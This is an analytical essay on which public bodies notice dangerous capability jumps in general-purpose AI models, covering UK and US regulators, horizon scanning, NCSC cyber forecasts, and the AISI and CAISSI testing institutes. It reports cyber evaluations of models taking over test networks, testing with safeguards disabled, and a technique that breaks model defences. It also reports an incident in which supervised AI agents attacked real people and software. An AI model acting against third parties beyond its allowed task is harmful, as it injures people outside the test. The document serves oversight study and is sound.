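# Who notices when AI models gain capabilities that no single regulator covers

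## Capabilities that no single regulator covers

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are not built for any one industry. The same model can summarise a contract, fix a computer program, explain a blood test and draft a campaign speech. Most governments, however, supervise technology through sector regulators, which each cover one field, such as finance, medicines or broadcasting. When a new version of a model turns out to be much better at something dangerous, it is often unclear which regulator should notice and which should act.

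A capability is something a model can do when a competent user prompts it and gives it suitable tools. A public body's remit is the set of matters that law or official instruction makes it responsible for. Capabilities grow with each new model, but a remit stays the same until a parliament or minister changes it.

### One model, many skills

Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, including source code, chemistry papers and political speeches. They then train them further on set tasks and on ratings of their answers. Both stages adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers a model uses for everything it does, so improving one skill tends to improve others. A developer who tries to improve a model's programming will usually also improve its ability to find security flaws, because finding a flaw is largely a matter of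 reading code closely and working out which input would break the programmer's assumptions. The ability to keep a long task on track carries over to an even wider range of work. But the gains are uneven, and developers cannot tell from a training plan which skills will change or by how much.

Improvements in a model also spread to the products that other firms build on it. The British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing, said that any improvement or defect in such a model could quickly affect every product adapted from it. It also conceded that large language models, which produce text, were unlikely to be directly "caught" within any single regulator's remit.

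A sector regulator normally sees only how its own sector uses a model. A bank supervisor, for example, can ask a bank how it uses a model to approve loans, but usually has no dealings with the company that trained the model and no occasion to ask what else the model can do. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, described a similar limit in February 2026, in evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). He said Ofcom's powers over AI are "really at the deployment and use-case level", and only within the sectors that Parliament has given it.

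The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the whole economy, including when personal data is used to train a model. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) also works across sectors. When a committee member asked about approving or refusing new AI products in advance, the ICO and EHRC witnesses said their organisations could not do so. Firms must consult the ICO about higher-risk processing of personal data, but it cannot veto that processing. Computer Weekly, reporting on the hearing, counted at least 13 UK regulators whose remits involve AI and none dedicated to it.

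Three capabilities show how the existing bodies line up:

- Cyber-offence is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. In the UK the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on defence, the police pursue the criminals and sector regulators oversee the security of services such as energy and water; in the US much of the civilian defensive work belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
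- Help with laboratory protocols means guiding someone through the steps of an experiment, including experiments with dangerous organisms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle such organisms, and defence scientists study the weapons risk, but neither job amounts to supervising a chatbot.
- Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. Ofcom covers broadcasters and many online services, the ICO covers the use of personal data to target people, and the Electoral Commission covers campaign money.

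### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no regulator has the remit. Breeze told the committee that the rapid spread of AI products had produced "edge cases" for Ofcom, some in a grey area and some, on investigation, outside its powers. His examples were AI chatbots and image generators, some of whose activity did not fall squarely within online safety regulation. Parliament had written the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where users share material with one another. A chatbot that persuades one person in a private conversation fits neither description well, so this gap is a problem for anyone worried about persuasion.

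Breeze also said he could not immediately think of anything that none of the three regulators covered, since the other two work across the economy. They do cover many harms, but only where their laws apply. William Malcolm of the ICO said his office had the powers it needed to the extent that a harm relates to the processing of personal data. A model could write a working attack on a water company's control system without processing personal data or discriminating against anyone. In the 2023 white paper, ministers gave AI biosecurity risks as an example of what a central government function should monitor, reasoning that many AI risks do not fit neatly within one regulator's remit and could go unaddressed.

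In other cases several bodies each hold part of the remit, and each can wait for another to act. One example is a chatbot that people use for comfort when they are unhappy. If it is a companion, it seems to fall under online safety or consumer law. If it is a therapist, it may be a medical device, which would involve the medicines regulator. Either way, it collects intimate data, which concerns the ICO. Breeze told the hearing that somebody would need to "tease out" the distinction between companion and therapist if Parliament created a co-ordinating body. Nobody there testified that a harmful product had slipped through while regulators waited, so the example shows only that remits overlap and that this could cause delay.

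The remaining possibility is that one body clearly has the remit but has no access to the model, or lacks the staff to test it. CISA was in this position in April 2026. Anthropic had decided against a public release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had instead given access to more than 40 organisations. CISA was not among them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency was using the model, and the Commerce Department's testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency could not run the model itself, while the banks and power companies that look to CISA for advice were asking what to expect.

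Even with access, CISA might have lacked the necessary skills. It had by then lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported fears among former officials and industry leaders that CISA no longer had the capacity to help infrastructure operators prepare. British regulators' resources vary widely. Ofcom told the parliamentary inquiry that it employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC said that its whole annual budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as a 35% cut over ten years.

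By June CISA had full access to the model, but the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use it, an unnamed US official told Defense One (2026). Access had come only about a week before, so the delay may have been short. Still, CISA had both the remit and the model, and was held up by an office with a different part of the authority. Fixing one gap can expose another, and a government that treats every gap as a shortage of powers will often choose the wrong remedy. New law would help Ofcom with chatbots, but in April CISA lacked an account and people to use it.

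### The British case for regulating uses

The UK is the clearest official example of leaving AI capabilities to sector regulators, because its government chose to do so and explained why. Its 2023 white paper sets out this approach, which officials call context-based, under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology". Existing regulators were to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, to AI wherever it appeared in their fields.

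The main reason was that risk depends on use. The government argued that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as one used in medical diagnosis, even if both use the same technology. Regulators who know a field can also weigh the risk of using AI there against what would be lost by not using it. The government said a new AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing expert bodies. Ministers also thought it would hamper innovation to make developers of foundation models responsible merely because other people might use those models in many ways.

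The basic position stayed the same after the governing party changed in 2024. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister in the current government, said in a written answer of February 2026 that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications. His answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister in the House of Lords defended "context-specific regulation" again in July, in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

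This is a good argument for hospitals and banks, because a regulator already knows them and they have a licence to lose. It is much weaker for the capabilities at issue here. A criminal who uses a model to break into a network does not apply for permission, and the point of use is the attack, when it is too late for a regulator to be useful. Generality therefore supports the minister's conclusion for most products but undermines it for a small number of dangerous skills, for which the model itself is the last convenient place to check.

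The white paper anticipated this problem. It promised central functions inside government to scan for new developments, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and clarify who was responsible for new ones. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, this central team was to propose a remedy, such as changing a remit to cover it. This was a sensible design for the problem. Yet three and a half years later, the parliamentary inquiry's final report, also titled *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that many regulators were charged with tackling some AI harms while no single body co-ordinated the regulation of AI. The committee was concerned about people who suffer harm and cannot get redress, rather than a sudden gain in hacking skill, but the same co-ordinator is missing in both cases.

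The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. At the February hearing, one of its members, Shami Chakrabarti, compared AI with medicines, a large industry that does great good and can do great damage, and that no developed country would leave without its own regulator. Breeze replied that the choice depends on what AI resembles. If it is like electricity, governments should leave it to the sectors where its effects are most acute, but if it is like pharmaceuticals, it may need something more specific. Neither comparison fits very well. Electricity from a new power station does the same things as electricity from an old one, whereas a new model may do things its predecessor could not. A medicine has a stated purpose that a regulator can test it against. A general-purpose model does not, so an approval body would have to decide which capabilities to look for. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who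 chairs the EHRC, argued for a more modest first step, which was to fund the existing regulators properly and fund them to work together.

The government has since become less confident in its existing framework but has not changed course. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the framework would always be enough as capabilities develop, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By early December the government planned to seek international agreement on safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to leave dedicated legislation until afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

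### The steps of the job

Whatever the legal arrangements, somebody has to do roughly the following when a model gains a capability that matters.

1. Look for early signs, in research papers, company announcements and incidents. Governments call the organised version of this horizon scanning.
2. Get access to the model, preferably before its release.
3. Measure what it can do, and work out whether the gain is a capability jump: larger than the recent trend predicted, or the first success at a kind of task that no model could do before.
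4. Check that the result matters outside the test. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little help to a beginner at the bench.
5. Assign the capability to an owner, the agency responsible for acting on it.
6. Refer the finding to that owner, in a form its staff can use and are allowed to see.

A body can notice new capabilities without having the power to regulate them. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. Its remit is defined by capabilities rather than sectors, and the risk areas in its *Our Research Agenda* include cyber misuse, dual-use science and human influence, which cover all three running examples. Its partners include the NCSC, the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The agenda mentions no laboratory safety regulator, but this may mean little because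 AISI deliberately leaves the details of its scientific work out of the document. AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). None of this lets AISI order a company to do anything.

Regulators can have the opposite problem. Ofcom can investigate a company, and at the time of the February hearing it was doing so over Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, but the chatbot was already available to the public.

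The separation is less clean at the second step. A body with no legal powers can read papers and analyse results, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company disagrees with the public assessment of a model's safety. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had already tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

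## What horizon-scanning units can and cannot see

Any government can do horizon scanning. Its main weakness is that scanners mostly read what other people have already written, and a new capability may exist inside a company for months before anyone outside writes about it.

### How a scan works

A scanning team first chooses its sources, which for AI usually include test results, conversations with specialists and published material. Government teams can sometimes add secret material. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of threats to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. A poor choice of sources is hard to repair because later steps use only what the team has collected.

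The team then gathers weak signals, a term associated with the business strategist Igor Ansoff. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), Ansoff started from the observation that most of the firms surprised by the 1970s oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though people had blamed earlier corporate crises on a lack of them.

Ansoff graded a signal by how much the manager knows. At the lowest level, the manager senses only that there is a threat or an opportunity. At each higher level, the manager also knows, in turn, its source, roughly what its effects will be and when, which responses are available, and how things will turn out. A signal is weak when the manager's knowledge is near the bottom of this scale. A passing remark in a research paper that a model found a real software flaw belongs there, and a government test in which a model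 takes over a company network belongs nearer the middle. A manager who waits for the top of the scale may have no time to respond, so Ansoff advised starting with flexible responses that take few resources and committing more as knowledge improves.

The next step is filtering. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation research institute, studied this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her book on why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States even though American code-breakers were reading some of Japan's messages. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her conclusion as Americans not seeing the signals amid the noise. She also warned that signals look clear after the event, when everybody knows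 which ones mattered, and anyone judging old AI forecasts has the same unfair advantage.

Filtering is hard even for a good team, because few of the items it reads point to a real change. Suppose, for illustration, that a team reads 1,000 items in a year, 10 of which point to a real change, and that it flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. It will raise 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so roughly six in seven will be false. A stricter filter would remove many of the false warnings but probably lose some of the 8 correct ones.

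People also filter out signals for worse reasons. In later work, Ansoff described three filters: the sources an organisation watches, the assumptions its analysts bring, and what powerful people are willing to hear. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) applied this idea to corporate decisions in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) concluded in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they are bad at amplifying them. This literature is about companies, so it applies to governments only by analogy, though I see no reason to expect ministries to do better.

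The analysts then judge how likely each remaining change is and how much it would matter. British intelligence assessors use "unlikely" to mean about 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

Finally, the team reports to somebody, which works best when a named minister or official has to reply by a certain date, even if only to say that the government will do nothing. If no named person has to reply, a warning can lapse without anyone deciding to ignore it.

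### Who does the scanning

| Unit | Parent body | Main output | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | UK science department | Foresight studies and scenarios | Prime minister, cabinet and departments |
| Central AI Risk Function | UK science department | Assessments of AI risks across sectors | Ministers and departments |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial conduct regulators | Papers on emerging technologies | The four regulators and the firms they oversee |
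| Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme | Singapore's National Security Coordination Secretariat | Scans, and software for analysts | Government agencies |
| Joint Research Centre | European Commission | Reports on weak signals in science and technology | The Commission's policy departments |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | US defence department | Analysis of where advanced AI is heading | Department leaders and the defence committees of Congress |

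The British units divide the work but leave some of it uncovered. The Government Office for Science can look at any subject, and before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park it published scenarios for AI in 2030. It presented these as possible futures rather than predictions, so they give nobody a date to prepare for. The Central AI Risk Function comes closest to the central team that ministers promised in their 2023 white paper. The regulators' forum is useful for questions that its four members share, such as how data protection and consumer law apply to a new product, but cyber-offence and laboratory work are mostly outside their remits.

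Singapore started its programme in 2004, after the SARS outbreak, and put it close to the prime minister. That position helps with the last step of a scan, because the office can press several ministries at once. The Joint Research Centre's strength is the volume of scientific literature its analysts can cover, using text-mining software to look for fast-growing topics. This method works well for fields whose researchers publish early, but much less well for unreleased AI models.

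The American committee has the clearest deadline. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the defence department to set it up by 1 April 2026 and to report by 31 January 2027. Its subjects include the path towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The law gives the committee only until the end of 2027, so Congress may get little from it beyond one report. The committee also works for the armed forces, so another body would still have to take responsibility for a finding about, say, persuasion of voters.

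Two scientific efforts do something similar for the whole world. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members are to write a yearly summary for a new dialogue between governments. Neither effort recommends particular policies. Both give governments a shared account of what researchers know, which is valuable when governments disagree about whether a risk is real. But because they review evidence that has already been published, they are poorly suited to giving early warning.

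### The British cyber forecasts, looked back on

The NCSC's forecasts are a good test of the method because the agency publishes them, dates them and uses the probability scale, so outsiders can check their accuracy.

The first, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, but unevenly. Novices would gain most in phishing, where an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or opening a harmful file. The agency expected AI to give "minimal" help to the most capable states, and none to novices, with lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Malware and the search for software flaws would continue to rely on human expertise. The analysts assumed no major breakthrough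 in AI during the period and said this assumption needed regular review.

The second, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. By then the analysts thought the most important development would be AI help in finding and exploiting software flaws. They noted that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and they expected it to shrink further. But they judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027 and wrote that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. They also wrote that "technical surprise is likely."

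AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack was automated from end to end, but it was hardly advanced, because the network had no active defenders. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of the model completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts and one on a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10.

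AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December the two OpenAI models took over a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models had to devise new techniques and build or repair their own tools, and that the faster one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. However, the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in the router settings also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

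In May 2025 the NCSC correctly singled out the discovery of software flaws, the capability that made Mythos Preview alarming eleven months later. It also correctly predicted that attackers would mostly improve existing methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen passwords or trickery. This supports the second prediction less than it seems to, because a phishing message written by a model is still counted as phishing.

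The judgement on full automation is harder to assess. An event judged "unlikely" still has about a one in three or four chance of happening, so one contrary event would not prove the analysts wrong. They were also writing about real attackers, so a laboratory test does not directly contradict them. The best-known real case partly supports them. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which its Claude model did 80–90% of the work while people made a handful of key decisions. Still, by the end of 2026, anyone who took the forecast to mean that models themselves would need skilled human help until 2027 had been badly misled.

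The NCSC's biggest error was about who would have these skills. In both forecasts it expected the most advanced uses to belong, at least at first, to states and others with good training data and rare expertise. Instead, the capability arrived in general-purpose models that companies had built for many other purposes. The agency partly allowed for this in 2024, when it called it a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. Its expectation was reasonable for attackers building a specialised hacking tool, but they turned out not to need one.

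The NCSC's view kept changing during 2026. In April its head, Richard Horne, said in an interview that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" but were "not finding new attacks" (Manthorpe 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). On 3 November the agency published a new judgement that it was highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The Zero Energy result and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed four weeks later. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the IT supplier fromIT, the agency now thinks that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That would include the agency's own forecast of May 2025.

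### Whether anyone acted

The forecasts did reach ministers. Pat McFadden, then a senior cabinet minister, presented the second one at the NCSC's annual conference and described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. At the following year's conference, the government announced £90 million for digital defences. The forecasts may not have prompted that spending. Horne said at the same event that hostile governments were now behind most of the serious incidents, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), and that would have been reason enough to spend the money.

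Organisations outside government had less reason to respond. The web page for the May 2025 forecast lists nearly everybody as an intended reader, including organisations of all sizes, the self-employed, the public sector and cyber security professionals, and none of them had to reply. Eighteen months later, the NCSC was still complaining in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to old weaknesses that AI could now find. Many probably did improve their defences, but the attacks of 2026 show that plenty had not done the most practical thing the NCSC had asked for, which was to fix known flaws.

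The clearest follow-up was between two public bodies, and it was a response to a test result more than to a forecast. After the April test, AISI built harder test networks in consultation with the NCSC, which also helped review the security design of Zero Energy.

### Common failures, and the case for scanning anyway

Critics can point out that scanners without access to an unreleased model have to reason from the last public one, so the first sign of a jump in capability may be the developer's own announcement. Defenders reply that scanning is meant to tell testers and agencies where to look, not to measure models. The NCSC's record supports them, since its analysts predicted the direction of change a year early, though they got the speed wrong. A government with that kind of warning can hire people, arrange access and commission tests in the right field, but it cannot tell a water company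 when to expect trouble.

Slow publication is a separate problem that better sources would not solve. About 15 months passed between the NCSC's first two forecasts and 18 before its new judgements, while Mythos Preview improved markedly in one month. The usual result is a report that was accurate when finished but out of date when people read it. The *International AI Safety Report* accepted this criticism and published two shorter updates in late 2025, because one edition a year was too slow. Defenders can also point out that much of the advice stays useful for longer than the forecast. Installing security fixes quickly was sensible in 2024 and is more urgent now, whichever model comes next.

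When a report is full of advice for "organisations" or "government" and gets no published reply, it is a sign that its warnings were addressed to no one in particular. Some analysts prefer to keep a little distance from ministers, and they have a point, since a minister who must respond to a warning has a motive to soften it before publication. A duty to reply after publication would avoid most of that risk. It would also cost little, and I think it is the most useful change a government could make to its horizon scanning.

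Another problem is that there are too many warnings. Between April and December 2026, British organisations heard about warning shots, a two-year forecast of attacks on infrastructure and a major step change, with similar advice each time. Each warning was reasonable on its own, but busy managers may stop telling them apart. Frequent warnings can still be justified, because missing a real danger can do far more harm than checking a false one. In the earlier example, where one warning in seven was right, responding to all of them is worthwhile if a justified response saves more than seven times what each response costs. This condition is easy to meet when the response is a phone call or an extra test and much harder when it means rebuilding a network, which is a good argument for Ansoff's advice to start small.

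A horizon-scanning unit can miss dangers outside its remit. The NCSC said its May 2025 forecast did not cover influence operations, such as campaigns to sway public opinion. That was a proper limit for a cyber agency, but the same models that got better at hacking might also have become more persuasive, and even an excellent cyber scan would not have picked that up.

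## What the testing institutes look for and which models they see

A testing institute can run a model itself instead of waiting for someone to write about it. It can still miss a new capability if it has no test for that kind of skill or no access to the model. Its choice of tests depends largely on its mandate, and its access to models depends on its deals with AI companies.

### AISI in Britain

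The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 from a taskforce set up earlier that year with £100 million. Its original mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which is about as close as any public body has come to a mandate to watch for capability jumps. AISI now describes its mission more broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI was also meant to work with developers to make models more secure before release, and to base government policy on independent evidence. AISI cannot license models or block their release.

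The AI Security Institute gives priority to risks that could do severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It therefore chose six fields: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research skills that could also help someone make a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems that might escape human control, human influence, and society's resilience as AI spreads.

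AISI tests some of the six more deeply than others. When it published its agenda in May 2025, its cyber team already had more than 80 automated tests. The team also used what AISI calls expert probing, in which hackers and AI specialists work with a model to find out how much it can do and how little human help it needs. The criminal misuse team mostly had a long list of questions about crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, unsubstantial or substantial. AISI acknowledged that this measures a model's willingness to help more than its ability. The test could easily miss the difference if a new model was much better at planning a fraud but no more willing to help. AISI has since built a more demanding test around three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

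In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. These changes did little to weaken its ability to spot dangerous new skills, because bias is a fault in how a model behaves rather than something it becomes able to do, and the institute kept its work on persuasion and loss of control.

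AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it is the largest government team working on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported £500 million of new money in the autumn Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, but gave no separate figure for AISI. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

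Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, then broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, so the people who test whether models can change minds no longer work in the same department as the people who make policy about it. But AISI is now much closer to the prime minister. On 29 November it sent him a letter about the growing risks, and he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day.

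### CAISSI in the United States

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month that Britain founded its own. The administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards but does not regulate.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial AI, though testing for safety and vulnerabilities would continue. FedScoop wrote that the institute's main role looked more or less the same.

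On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, and the centre took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Apart from the change in vocabulary, its list of duties is almost the same as the one Lutnick issued in 2025.

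According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks. "Demonstrable" is more awkward for a body that might be the first to notice a new capability, because nobody can demonstrate one until somebody has looked for it. A cautious manager could take the word as a reason to test only where others have already found problems.

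CAISI also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, helps write voluntary standards, and represents the US abroad in opposing regulation it considers burdensome. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks. The same recruitment page describes its biology work as evaluating computational skills, including predicting and designing biological molecules, which is somewhat different from checking whether a chatbot can talk a beginner through an experiment.

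The American mandate hardly mentions persuasion. CAISSI looks for malign foreign influence, but only from adversaries' systems. The omission fits the politics of the time, when, according to a presentation by NIST (2026), the Action Plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation from its framework for managing AI risks. CAISSI does measure foreign political bias in models, but a model can repeat a government's line without being persuasive. If an American model became much more persuasive than its predecessor, the centre's staff would have no clear instruction to find out.

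### Which capabilities are on the lists

The table below compares AISI's agenda and CAISSI's mandate with two documents from 2024, the evaluation guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute and South Korea's statement launching its own institute. The Japanese guide advises companies on testing their own products, and the Korean statement is short, so a gap in either of those columns means less than a gap in the first two.

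| Capability | AISI | CAISSI | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Listed | Listed | Only as harmful output about crime | Only as misuse in general |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Only as harmful output about terrorism | Only as misuse in general |
| Help with fraud and other crime | Listed | Not listed | Listed, as harmful output | Only as misuse in general |
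| Persuasion | Listed | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | Listed, as manipulation | Not listed |
| Escaping human control | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Building better AI models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The institutes pay the most attention to cyber-offence and weapons, which are obvious concerns for any national security body. Their attention to persuasion varies. Singapore's institute, which is based at a university, does not fit the table because it organises its work by method, such as testing and safe model design, rather than by dangerous capability.

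The last row is the most surprising, since a model that can do AI research could speed up progress in all the others. AISI's November letter to the prime minister was largely about this. In it, AISI warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read out. So an institute can notice things that are not on its list, and AISI says its list may change. But a listed field gets a permanent team, a set of tests and past results to compare a new model with. Without those, a capability has to become fairly obvious before anyone can say much about it.

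### How an institute gets hold of a model

Institutes usually get access to a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers, through a voluntary agreement. The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements cover evaluations before release and also research, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions.

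NIST's March presentation gives the usual terms. The centre gets privileged access to models before and after release, and shares its results with the company in confidence so that the company can improve its safeguards. The company waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid much of the testing, such as tricking a model into breaking its own rules. CAISI also has separate agreements with outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, that give it private test questions. Developers have never seen these questions, so they cannot have trained their models on them.

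The AI Security Institute's arrangements are similar but seem to lean more towards joint research. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying society's resilience. Some companies give it deeper access. In July it described attacking the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

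The version of a model that testers receive matters as much as when they receive it. A commercial model usually refuses to write an attack on a power station, and separate filters may block the request before it reaches the model. Testers who see only refusals learn that the safeguards work, but not what the model could do if they failed. So developers sometimes give institutes a version with fewer safeguards, as with the OpenAI models that AISI ran on its Zero Energy network. Testers need separate tests to measure what the model can do without safeguards and how much work it takes to get past them. The amount of work can change quickly. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that breaks even the best-defended systems with a single reusable attack.

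Testing dangerous models with fewer restraints is risky. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained action against real people and organisations. One of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to attack software that other people rely on. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Narayan told Parliament that standard security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. AISI stopped the work, investigated, and published its findings. It then tightened its limits on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. Developers deciding whether to give AISI a powerful model can still reasonably ask how the institute will contain it.

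To get results before release, testers often have to work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2025, when it examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misbehaviour. Testing an early copy gives the company time to fix problems and the government time to prepare. But training continues after the copy is made, so the public may get a more capable model than the one the institute tested. Mythos Preview's improvement within a month shows how large that difference can be. A short test can also understate the capability of the version it covers. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so testers need generous usage limits as well as early access.

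Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download the weights, but they normally do so only after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the American centre published its assessment afterwards. In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

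By that stage, a bad test result cannot lead to a recall. People who have downloaded the model can keep it and remove its safeguards with further training. Developers can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI tested this approach on AI models of proteins and found that it works, but its effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

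### How long before anyone can download it

Institutes see many closed models early, which can give them warning of capabilities that open models will have later. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber capability of closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

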